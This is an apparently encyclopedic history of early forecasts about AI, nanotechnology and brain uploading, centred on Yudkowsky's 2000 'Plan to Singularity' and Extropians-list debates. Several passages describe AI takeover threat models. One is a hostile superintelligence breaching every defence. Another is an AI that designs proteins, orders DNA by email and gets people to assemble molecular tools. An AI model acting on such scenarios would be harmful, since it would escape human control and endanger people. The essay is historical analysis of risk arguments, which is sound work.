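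By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which implies that top speeds had doubled about every thirteen months since 1997. Its speed was well short of 10¹⁵ but above Moravec's estimate for the brain, so the hardware for the low estimate had arrived within the period Bostrom gave. However, Bostrom saw no sign of a dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

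The 2005 postscript also widened the range of estimates. Blue Brain, a new Swiss and IBM project, aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail. Simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, some two hundred times Bostrom's high estimate. Bostrom also gave nanotechnology a larger role, since mature nanotechnology could make uploading possible. He described uploading as an extreme version of his brain-based approach to software.

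In March 2008 Bostrom explained that in outlining "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033, he had not meant to deny the case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superhuman AI by that date at less than 50 percent. By then he was also writing about which order of technologies would be safest.

### Why hardware is not enough

A computer as powerful as the brain is no use without a program to run on it. Hanson asked Moravec why anyone should think a lack of computing power had held AI back. Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help much there. Another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, pointed to the "fifth generation"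 AI project, which had emphasized how many logical inferences its machines could make per second but produced little.

Hanson also noticed an odd implication. If the computing power available to each researcher determines how fast AI advances, funders could speed it up by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations get human-level hardware in year 20. If funders keep only ten and give each a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Moravec thereby conceded part of the objection, because he made human effort a second requirement, and he had no estimate of how much was necessary.

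Evolution produced human intelligence through small steps that were each useful, so Moravec thought engineers could develop the software for robots the same way, selling the results as they went. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described four generations of robots, comparable in turn to reptiles, mammals, primates and humans, with the last arriving between 2030 and 2040. A 1995 magazine profile in Elon University's database of predictions also gives 2040 for robots as smart as people. These dates are later than his dates for the hardware alone, so Moravec did not assume that intelligence would appear as soon as computers were fast enough.

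Ajeya Cotra revived the argument in 2020 with a report on AI timelines that used comparisons with the brain, among other methods. According to the review *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 50 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach, partly through an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first follows a steady trend, and not knowing either of the others is enough to spoil the forecast.

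In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended giving hardware the most weight. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, so hardware probably accounted for more of the progress. Faster machines, he added, also help researchers find better software by letting them run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy replied that even a fixed number of researchers keeps improving the algorithms, and doubted that any amount of computing would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

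A comparison of chess programs that Paul Christiano posted in the same discussion supports both of them. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. But better algorithms matter more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs barely improve with extra computing. Faster hardware therefore helps a great deal, but only while researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it.

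Frontier AI now uses far more computing than Moravec's or Bostrom's estimates required. Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A brain running at Bostrom's high estimate would need about 160 years to perform that many, and one running at Moravec's estimate would need about 160,000 years. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training computation since 2010 to higher spending rather than better chips. In 1998, Moravec thought nobody would pay for a large machine just to develop AI. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure.

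## The Plan to Singularity: building AI before nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky announced on 1 January 2000 at the age of twenty, proposed a way to make sure that AI arrived before nanotechnology and the war he expected nanotechnology to cause. Moravec and Bostrom tried to work out when ordinary computers would be powerful enough for AI, but Yudkowsky cared more about which technology would come first.

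Yudkowsky set 2010 as his target for AI because he thought someone would probably have to build it by then to beat nanotechnology. He did not think 2010 was the most likely date. He called this kind of planning "navigation", meaning that he was choosing between possible futures instead of predicting a single one.

### The dates and the deadline

Yudkowsky's CRNS ("Current Rate, No Singularity") dates leave out any help one technology might give another. He therefore assumes no molecular computers in his date for AI, and no molecular machines to scan the brain in his date for uploading.

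For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in a 1995 *Wired* article. After allowing for other experts' guesses and more recent news, he gave a 95 percent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65 percent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. Reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. Elsewhere in the same document he wrote that the deadline might be closer to 2005. Months earlier, in July 1999, he had still been saying 2015, according to a message quoted in a reply by Clark (1999), *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*.

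He called his other dates best guesses and did not explain where they came from. The last column below shows how much earlier each technology would have to arrive to meet a 2010 deadline.

| Technology | CRNS date | Years to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, revised to 2010 or earlier | (sets the deadline) |
| First adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
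| Devices linking human minds to computers | 2020 | 10 |
| First people with brains modified in childhood start contributing | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Uploading in general use | 2060 | 50 |

Counting from 2000, an AI project would have to do twenty years' work in ten, and an uploading project forty. Yudkowsky also thought AI was easier to speed up because it is easy to invest in, and he considered it basically impossible for uploading to come first. No amount of money could remove the delay in modifying children's brains, since the children would still have to grow up. The altered adults were only five years behind, but he valued them mainly because they might be hard to corrupt.

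Even if a project had met the 2010 target, nanotechnology could easily have arrived first. If the 35 percent chance outside Yudkowsky's 65 percent range is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had a 17.5 percent chance of arriving before 2007 and a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2012. A straight line between those points gives about a 37 percent chance that it would exist by 2010. The revised date raises that chance to at least 50 percent. Under the original figures, finishing the AI by 2005, as Yudkowsky preferred, would have cut the risk to about 12 percent.

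His evidence for such an early nanotechnology date was weak. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He thought the graph was obsolete because laboratories could already produce any DNA sequence, turn it into a protein, and use a fine probe to position single atoms and bond them together. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010." But none of those achievements was a machine that could build other machines. Yudkowsky also wrote that 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. That may be true, but finding the right design without that information could still take decades.

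### Why he expected a war

Yudkowsky thought the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange because of particular features of nuclear weapons that nanotechnological weapons would lack. In a message to the Extropians list in January 1999, he wrote that nanotechnology was far more destructive, that countries could develop it with less visible warning, and that it gave a greater advantage to whoever struck first. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still retaliate after an attack. If a surprise attack could destroy that ability, each side would have a reason to attack first. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting ahead might also launch its missiles while they were still useful.

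He took much of this from Gubrud's paper, which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. In the paper, which is in the Foresight Institute's archive, Gubrud warned that older systems, including nuclear weapons, could become vulnerable to new kinds of attack. Gubrud also thought that if rival forces operated close together at sea and in space, the side that struck first would have an advantage.

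Yudkowsky worried most about the early, crude stages of nanotechnology. He argued that if one country suddenly got everything Drexler had described, it could take over the world without much of a fight. But he expected nanotechnology to start out primitive, which would lead to an unstable competition and, as he put it a few days later, "wars fought with half-baked weapons."

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (August 1999), Yudkowsky estimated how long different applications would take once nanotechnology existed. He expected self-copying weapons after three months, spaceships after six months, defences against accidental grey goo after a year, a working Moon colony after two years and uploading after four. He thought there would never be a defence against goo designed as a weapon. If nanotechnology arrived in 2010, these figures put uploading in about 2014, well before his date for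 AI, which is partly why others on the list thought uploading should come first. But self-copying weapons would have existed for nearly four years by then.

Yudkowsky suggested one way the war might start. Zyvex, a company trying to build an assembler, succeeds, and the US government confiscates the technology. The government then either conquers the world or tries to keep the technology secret, and if the secret gets out, another country launches a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Yudkowsky was not sure what would happen, but expected dictatorship or war.

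In the Plan, he admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. This gap is serious because his argument depends on weapons arriving well before any means of defense or escape. His three-month and one-year figures are guesses about these unknowns.

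### Speeding up AI

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted to spread the work across an industry, as had happened with the World Wide Web. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, along with a new programming language called Flare. Companies would then adapt the AI to their own needs, and their improvements would help the project.

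To attract those companies, he suggested starting with AI that helps programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. He considered source code the natural environment for a machine intelligence, since humans have no brain region specialized for it. Information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would give businesses a reason to adopt the system. He thought the closest existing thing to a seed AI was Lenat's EURISKO, which had also impressed Drexler. The Plan's timeline ended with a seed AI called Elisson and then "Transcendence", its rise to superhuman intelligence.

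Yudkowsky thought the project could begin with about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that work could continue for at least three years. This would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky himself to work on the AI. He conceded that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money.

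He soon dropped much of this strategy. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team might be able to develop a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought, perhaps without any AI industry. The deadline also became more of a forecast. By 2001, according to Garfinkel, he apparently believed that his small team would produce a smarter-than-human AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010."

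### Weighing the risks

Yudkowsky used an invented example to explain how to choose between futures. One action has a 30 percent chance of leading to "nanowar", his word for a war fought with nanotechnology, and a 50 percent chance of leading to a Singularity. A safer action reduces the chance of nanowar to 20 percent, but also the chance of a Singularity to 45 percent. The two actions can be compared by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding up the results.

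Yudkowsky did not assign any values to the outcomes, but suppose that a Singularity is worth 1, a nanowar is worth −*c*, and any other future is worth 0. The riskier action is then worth 0.50 − 0.30*c*, and the safer one 0.45 − 0.20*c*. The safer action is better if *c* is more than 0.5, meaning that a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. He thought a nanowar could end intelligent life permanently, so he would presumably have set *c* much higher than that. If *c* is 1, the safer action is worth 0.25 and the riskier one 0.20.

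Giving every other future a value of zero is a simplification, because a Singularity could still happen later in some of them. The safer action leaves more of these futures open (35 percent against 20 percent), so giving them some value would make that action look even better.

Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic when making real decisions. He looked for choices that were clear even if his numbers were off by a factor of ten. He concluded from the arithmetic that an action matters only as much as it changes the probabilities. For example, someone who prefers uploading to AI should still not sabotage AI projects, because fighting among people who want a Singularity would make it less likely by either route and make nanowar more likely.

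The example leaves out the danger from AI itself, which came up repeatedly on the Extropians list. In a March 1999 thread titled "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", den Otter (1999) objected that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people," and underestimated superintelligence. He wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, and to move to Mars in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, whereas there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you." He concluded that building AI as fast as possible was the best option, almost regardless of how likely the AI was to be hostile.

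This conclusion depends on how likely people are to survive without early AI. The same week, Yudkowsky called humanity's treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip," but said this was still far better than all the other hopeful outcomes combined. Someone who thinks humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving the arrival of nanotechnology should refuse a coinflip. Billy Brown (1999), who quoted the coinflip remark in his reply, thought the chances of surviving without an early AI were very good because he expected change to be gradual enough for people to cope with. However, he did not see much danger from superintelligence either, so he also wanted to go faster.

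In August, Yudkowsky described AI and nanotechnology as equally destructive if used as weapons, but said that an AI, unlike nanotechnology, can have a conscience. He hoped that a seed AI would go from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to use it as a weapon. But he was not sure, and wondered whether any technology capable of saving the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier.

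### If nanotechnology came first

The Plan includes several fallbacks in case nanotechnology came before AI. The first priority was to keep some people alive, probably in a "survival station" in space. The station would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a full society, be ready before military nanotechnology, and be out of the line of fire. Yudkowsky reasoned that if any intelligent life survived, someone would eventually build an AI. He wanted people to design as much of the stations as possible in advance, which Drexler had called "design ahead", so that they could build them soon after the first assembler appeared.

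He had been less hopeful nine months earlier, when he dismissed den Otter's Mars colony as fantasy and thought that even a station near Earth was probably not practical in the time available. By his own estimates, weapons would come three months after the first assembler and spaceships after six. The stations would then be too late to meet the requirement that they be ready before military nanotechnology, unless advance design saved at least three months.

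The fallback Yudkowsky considered most effective was a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would design in advance and run once molecular computers were available. It would make up for its lower intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, as Deep Blue did at chess. Yudkowsky believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov two, so he speculated that the machine was about a billionth as smart as Kasparov. (Moravec's figure of 200 million positions a second would make it a hundred-millionth.) If the program could identify which parts of itself needed improving, it might work its way up to human intelligence and beyond.

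Molecular computers would probably be one of the first products of nanotechnology, and might even be needed to make the first assembler. The Singularity could then follow nanotechnology very quickly. Yudkowsky left open whether computing power alone could produce human intelligence, but he thought human evolution suggested it was worth trying.

Yudkowsky had described an obvious problem with this approach a year earlier, in the January 1999 message *Major Technologies*. He predicted that a seed AI designed for almost unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, "during which someone will reduce the Earth to grey goo." If weapons arrived in three months, the program would have to work almost as soon as someone switched it on. The approach also resembles one of Gubrud's worst cases, in which assemblers arrive after the software for advanced AI is ready.

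Another possibility was to attach tiny devices to human neurons, which might make someone intelligent enough to write the seed AI or deal with the crisis another way. But devices that work safely inside a body are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so Yudkowsky expected the weapons to come first.

Yudkowsky's last fallback was for a nuclear war, which he thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might start. He expected such a war to set civilization back ten to fifty years but not to kill everyone, and AI and nanotechnology would then be in much the same race again. He therefore proposed storing research on AI and computer hardware somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia. He had earlier guessed that the industries needed for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, so without the stored research the second race might go worse than the first.

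### The 70 percent forecast

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast from this period is a 70 percent probability, which some later accounts describe as the chance that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015, and others as the chance that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity.

The 70 percent figure comes from a message by Yudkowsky that den Otter quoted and answered on 25 March 1999. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less," which implies at least a 70 percent chance that humanity would not survive. His "most realistic" dates were 2020 for a seed AI to reach superintelligence and before 2015 for nanowar. His earliest dates were 2006 for Elisson and 2003 for nanowar. He gave no separate probability for nanowar.

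Four days later, another list member, Lyle Burkhead, told Yudkowsky and den Otter that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky answered that if there was obviously a 1 percent chance of Earth being destroyed, there was no reason to rule out 10, 70 or 95 percent. His answer also fits the reading that the 70 percent referred to Earth's destruction.

Nanotechnology probably did not account for all of the risk, however. Yudkowsky remarked that AI was a coinflip and that a good result from it was about ten times as likely as all the other happy outcomes together. If the chance of survival was 30 percent, then about 27 of those 30 points come from AI that treats people well, and about 27 of the 70 points for not surviving come from AI that does not. That leaves about 43 points for nanowar and everything else. On these numbers, AI arrives in time in more than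 half of all futures, which is hard to reconcile with a realistic date for AI at least five years after the date for nanowar. Yudkowsky may never have meant the numbers to be combined.

The Plan supports the claim that he thought nanotechnology was more than 70 percent likely by 2015. His curve there gives a 65 percent chance for 2007 to 2015. If the remaining 35 percent is split evenly between earlier and later years, the total chance by 2015 is about 82 percent. The forecast in the 1999 message is about whether humanity would survive, not when nanotechnology would exist.

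### Friendly AI first

Yudkowsky returned to the question of order in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He still wanted AI before nanotechnology, but now said it had to be "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe and beneficial to people. By then he considered designing such AI a difficult problem that someone had to solve before building a superintelligence.

In the chapter he argues that the right order depends on whether solving one problem helps with the other, not on which technology is more dangerous in itself. A Friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help make an AI Friendly, and people who survived its arrival would still have to face AI. Unlike the Plan, this argument does not depend on when nanotechnology arrives, so it still applies if the forecast for 2010 was wrong. It does assume that developers can build a Friendly AI without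 first building an unfriendly one.

In 2000 he considered a brute-force seed AI, which molecular computers would make possible, the most effective fallback. In 2008 he counted any increase in computing power as a net harm, because it lets people build an AI with less understanding of how minds work and does not help them make it safe. By that reasoning, his earlier fallback was a good example of what to avoid.

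Yudkowsky still believed that AI would quickly lead to nanotechnology. *The next 100 months*, a scenario from around the end of 1999, has an assembler spreading unnoticed through the atmosphere at 11 in the morning and the Singularity happening at 2 in the afternoon. In the slower version in the 2008 chapter, an AI works out how to design proteins, orders the DNA from commercial laboratories by email, and gets someone to mix the resulting proteins into a first set of molecular tools. He thought this might take about a week. If AI came first, nanotechnology would therefore soon follow, and an AI would have it before any army did, which makes the AI's goals all the more important.

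In December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. His messages from March 1999 were less confident, but he had been willing to go ahead at even odds. The Singularity Institute also changed direction, having begun as a project to build a seed AI as quickly as possible. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

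Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel objects that when Yudkowsky writes about those years, he mostly explains why he took so long to see the danger of AI, without examining why he was so confident in his forecasts about nanotechnology and his own project. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was barely twenty. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky's age is relevant and admits to deliberately picking out bad predictions, but he sees a similar pattern in Yudkowsky's later near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on a recent debate among veterans of the Extropians list, describes Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who changed his mind radically. He now wants people to hold off building it and supports enhancing human intelligence first.

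## Uploading or AI first: the Extropians' debate

*The Plan to Singularity* all but ruled out uploading as the first step, because Yudkowsky expected it to come twenty years after AI. He had defended that order on the Extropians list in July and August 1999, against members who thought uploading would come sooner or wanted it to come first. Five years earlier, Hanson (1994) had explained in *If Uploads Come First* how people could copy a mind long before they knew how to design one.

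### Copying a brain without understanding it

After nine years in AI research, Hanson suspected that designing an intelligent system from scratch was one of the hardest problems people would ever face. If so, computers might match the brain's power well before anyone could program them to think. Uploading offered a way round this problem because it resembled "porting" software to a new kind of computer. Programmers can do that without knowing how the software works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. The brain's equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells.

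Scientists would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit in the brain changes in response to the signals it receives. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its internal state and its connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. It should respond to the world as the original brain did, even if nobody understood how it produced thoughts. Hanson argued that good enough models of the units must exist because brains keep working despite small disturbances, though he admitted they might be hard to find. He expected early attempts to get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and thought most of these slightly inaccurate copies would go mad or attempt suicide.

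Most of the essay is about what would happen next. An upload can be copied with its skills, so the copy needs no childhood or training. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, even if it had to borrow the price of its brain and body. A few such lawyers would go on making copies until legal wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, although there would be more lawyers than ever. The same process would favour uploads content to work hard for little pay, so Hanson expected the population's values to evolve quickly in that direction.

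He still thought nearly everyone could gain. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares or had lent money to uploads could stop working and get richer. Those who had only their wages would need help, and he suggested taxing uploads to pay for it.

Hanson also opposed any attempt to delay uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads would then run faster and cost less to copy, making the change more sudden and more unequal. He thought that delaying assemblers would have the opposite effect unless people designed products for assemblers in advance, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up.

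His argument assumed that AI would be hard to build, and he expected the upload era to end once human-level AI became affordable. The argument did not require nanotechnology, although he used Drexler's designs to calculate that a person 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than normal. He did not give a date or claim that uploads would be safer than AI.

### Nanotechnology and the race

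The 1999 exchange began on 22 July, when den Otter called Yudkowsky's approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal." He wanted a project to develop uploading and then upload all its members simultaneously, so that none could get ahead of the others. Paul Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, agreed, and complained that he and den Otter seemed to be in a minority. He had always promoted intelligence amplification over AI, and said nothing had alienated him more from the movement.

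Yudkowsky answered with his CRNS dates, then 2015 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, 2040 for the first uploads and 2060 for uploading ordinary people. By those dates, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years and stop anyone from building an AI for 40. Den Otter replied that the periods were only 25 and 20 years, because the Singularity would come straight after the first uploads and anyone serious about survival had to be among them. He added that Yudkowsky's own plan left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was plenty of time for nanotechnology to wipe out civilization if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed.

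Clark thought the dates were inconsistent. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, he argued, uploading would be "pretty straightforward after that," and an uploaded mind a billion times faster than his own would already count as superhuman. He thought nobody could tell whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. He also doubted that ordinary people would have to wait twenty years to upload, since computers once available only to huge government agencies were already children's birthday presents.

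The CRNS dates left out this kind of help by design. Yudkowsky allowed four years between nanotechnology and uploading, which would put uploading in 2019, a year before his date for AI.

However, nanotechnology would help AI as well. Eugene Leitl, another list member, thought that with computers built by nanotechnology, it would be much easier to evolve programs into a superhuman AI than to make an upload. Uploading would require either preserving a brain with very little damage and scanning it destructively, or putting between a million and a billion tiny machines inside a living person's skull. Leitl thought this would be hard for people but trivial for an AI, which would probably have no interest in doing it for them. Yudkowsky similarly expected that by the time one computer could run thousands of uploaded people, even crude methods such as Leitl's evolving programs or Lenat's EURISKO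 would produce a superintelligence.

So Clark and den Otter had a good reason to expect uploading before 2040, but not to expect it before AI. Leitl's claim is also hard to assess. Evolving an AI, like copying a brain, would let people create a mind they did not understand, so Hanson's argument that design is difficult does not apply. But evolution might have to try an enormous number of programs before it found an intelligent one, and Leitl gave no estimate of how many.

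### Where the 2040 date came from

Yudkowsky told den Otter that he had taken his date for uploading from a paper by Ralph Merkle, which Hanson had also cited. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), written at Xerox, Merkle worked out what it would cost to map all the connections in a human brain with improved versions of existing tools, explicitly leaving out nanotechnology.

Machines would cut the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a micrometre thick. To follow the finest nerve fibres, Merkle wanted to distinguish details 10 nanometres across, a resolution that divides the brain into about 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes. A thousand electron microscopes, costing half a billion dollars in total, could record them all in three years. Software would then trace the nerve cells and reduce the images to a simplified wiring diagram. At 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the diagram would need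 about 10¹⁷ bits.

The main obstacle was the price of computing. Merkle assumed that analysing the images would take 10,000 operations per cube, which would have cost about $340 billion at the time. He expected that price to fall a hundredfold every decade, to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. He concluded that a project with a budget of about $1 billion could map a human brain in ten to twenty years, or between 1999 and 2009.

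Yudkowsky had remembered the paper as saying "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040." Den Otter checked the paper and found no such line. Yudkowsky then checked it too and conceded. He still recalled seeing an estimate of 2040 for uploading without nanotechnology, but could not say where.

The paper doesn't support an early date for uploading either. As Yudkowsky noticed on rereading it, Merkle was proposing a wiring diagram, not a working copy of a mind. Besides the diagram, Hanson's method needs the internal state of each unit and a model of how it behaves. Merkle thought chemical stains could reveal some of this, but said the subject deserved its own paper. He expected the diagram to be useful for AI, because studying natural brains might be quicker than working out the principles of intelligence from scratch. So his project could have brought both AI and uploading closer.

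### Den Otter's case for uploading first

Den Otter's main argument was that people might survive a disaster with nanotechnology but not one with AI. "Nanotech leaves some room for error," den Otter wrote, while AI left much less or none. Because grey goo is stupid and tries to take apart whatever it touches, people could avoid it, shelter behind molten rock or intense radiation, or perhaps surround themselves with inactive machines that the goo would mistake for more goo. A hostile superintelligence, however, would keep inventing new ways through every defence.

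He also thought people would have time to escape. A machine that can copy itself unaided takes more than basic nanotechnology, so he expected cheap spaceships and space habitats to come first. If nuclear war broke out before then, a simple bunker somewhere remote, such as Australia, might protect people until they could build a spaceship.

Yudkowsky's plan made sense only if a catastrophic war was very likely, and den Otter saw little evidence of that. Nuclear weapons had existed for more than fifty years without a nuclear war, which he considered "a pretty good precedent." Even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave most people alive, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody. He asked how likely a nuclear or nanotechnological war was in the next thirty years, how much damage it would do, and whether the threat justified staking everything on an AI.

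Den Otter did not expect an AI to be kind. He thought humans evolved altruism and honour because they are weak and have to cooperate, and that a nearly all-powerful mind would have no use for either. It would regard people much as people regard ants, except that people might create a rival to it. Even if its designers meant well, their program would contain bugs, which could get worse in unpredictable ways as the AI rewrote itself. He also warned that the military might build one first. Den Otter reminded Yudkowsky that he had changed his views radically before and might again, so he had little reason to be confident in his current ones. Yudkowsky admitted that he might not be worrying enough about the misuse of AI, and a few years later he changed his mind about the dangers of AI.

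Den Otter thought that a group of people who uploaded together would become several superintelligences instead of one, and would probably compromise rather than fight. He argued that the altruists among them would protect everyone else if the group kept their old personalities, and that otherwise humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put the chance of survival at more than 10 percent for humanity and up to 50 percent for the people who uploaded. He also thought AI researchers underestimated their own influence, since uploading could easily become the most likely route if some of the leading researchers switched to it.

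The plan also had problems. Den Otter wanted to survive the procedure himself and thought a scanned copy would be someone else, so he rejected the destructive scanning Hanson had described. That left gradual replacement, which is harder. He proposed testing it on animals and then on people who did not understand what uploading could do for them, such as keen computer gamers, an idea Yudkowsky at first took for a joke. His argument about selfishness also applies to uploads. If every superintelligence sheds its altruism, uploaded people will too, and nobody will protect the people who have not been uploaded.

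### Yudkowsky's case against waiting

Yudkowsky did not think nuclear history was much of a guide, because nanotechnological weapons differed from nuclear ones in ways that made him expect a war. By his count, only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet. With mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours, and too many people could do this for any balance of power to last. He also dismissed the idea that AI was the worse danger because it would destroy more thoroughly. If either technology could kill everyone, he saw little difference between vaporizing the Earth and merely "toasting it to charcoal."

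Yudkowsky objected most strongly to slowing AI down. In his reply of 28 July, he said that the likelihood of each outcome mattered far more than whether it took ten years or twenty. He argued that holding AI back might raise the chance of uploading coming first, but would raise the chance of the planet being destroyed first by much more. He added that den Otter could not stop only the research he disliked, because Yudkowsky was also working on ways to enhance human intelligence. He compared the attempt to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

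Yudkowsky already had the difficult task of getting AI developed before nanotechnology. Den Otter was asking him to get uploading developed before nanotechnology instead, to hold back AI, and to make sure that particular people were in the first group. Yudkowsky expected uploading to take twenty years longer than AI. He would have counted either as a success, so he saw no reason to give up AI, which he thought was more likely to succeed. He told den Otter to go ahead with uploading as long as he did not try to slow anyone else.

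Yudkowsky also doubted that uploads would be safer than an AI. He thought the first people to be uploaded would be "suicide volunteers" unless a superhuman intelligence was there to help. If he was right, uploading could not come first. Den Otter called this an assumption and said that if the procedure worked on a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, it could probably work on a person. A successful upload would still have to redesign itself, and Yudkowsky thought human minds were too messy to do that without a serious risk of insanity. He said he would trust an AI before he trusted an upgraded version of himself.

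He was far from sure that the AI would be friendly. He thought selfishness was a complicated emotion that a mind would not have by default, but the evidence was mixed. A superintelligence from an older civilization should already have consumed the Earth if such minds wanted more resources, or sent help if they liked to help others. He still put the chance of a benevolent superintelligence at 50 percent, as he had in March. A few days later he added that his estimate was 10 percent on some days and 70 percent on others, and that even at 10 percent an AI was still humanity's best chance.

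Yudkowsky supported this with a calculation that does not work. He gave den Otter at most a 1 percent chance of being among the first six people to upload, compared it with a 10 percent chance that an AI would be benevolent, and concluded that working on AI was ten times better. But this compares one man's chance of getting a place with the chance that an AI would treat everybody well. Den Otter pointed out that the first group to upload could just as well have 600 or 6,000 members.

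A fairer comparison should include the chance of surviving the wait. Suppose an AI would treat people well one time in ten, and uploads would do so half the time. If the AI is certain to arrive before any war, building it gives humanity a 10 percent chance. Waiting for uploads gives humanity half its chance of surviving until then, so waiting is better if that chance of survival is above 20 percent. If nanotechnology might arrive before the AI, the threshold is even lower. But if uploads are no kinder than AIs, as Yudkowsky believed, waiting is never better than building an AI that is certain to arrive in time. Waiting was therefore the better choice only if den Otter was right about both the war and the uploads.

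### Finney and the receding Singularity

All of these arguments relied on dates that were sixteen to forty-one years away. In October 1997, Finney had told the list why he distrusted such dates. "Actually I find that the Singularity stays about 20-30 years in the future," he wrote, and he said the same had been true of AI since the 1950s. In his view, people can guess what technology will do in the next ten years but have no real idea beyond twenty, so they tend to predict wonders just past that point. When the film *2001* came out, a Moon base and a crewed mission to Jupiter seemed plausible within about thirty years.

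Finney was answering a message in which Yudkowsky claimed that the forecast date was moving earlier. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, it had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995, or one year earlier for every year that passed. If this continued, the date would arrive halfway between 1995 and 2020, which he put at 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet." Finney asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky could only cite, from memory, a calculation by Moravec that he thought might have been from 1984. He dismissed the earlier predictions about AI as "wild optimism" because they were not based on past rates of progress.

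Yudkowsky's own forecasts were no steadier. In October 1997 he had given 2008 as the date of the Singularity. By March 1999 his most realistic date for AI was 2020, and by 2001 he was back to about 2008 or 2010. If a forecast can move by a decade in two years, a gap of five years between nanotechnology and AI means very little, and Yudkowsky's whole strategy rested on that gap. Finney's objection does not, however, show which technology will come first.

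### Facts and values

Most of the dispute was about facts. Den Otter and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon uploading would follow nanotechnology, how likely a war was, and whether anyone would survive it. Evidence could in principle settle such questions, and it did settle the one about Merkle's paper.

They also argued about whether a superintelligence would behave selfishly. Max More, the movement's founder, disagreed with den Otter, but for a different reason from Yudkowsky's. He thought that even very powerful minds would gain from cooperation, and that a superintelligence would see uploaded humans as additional partners rather than rivals.

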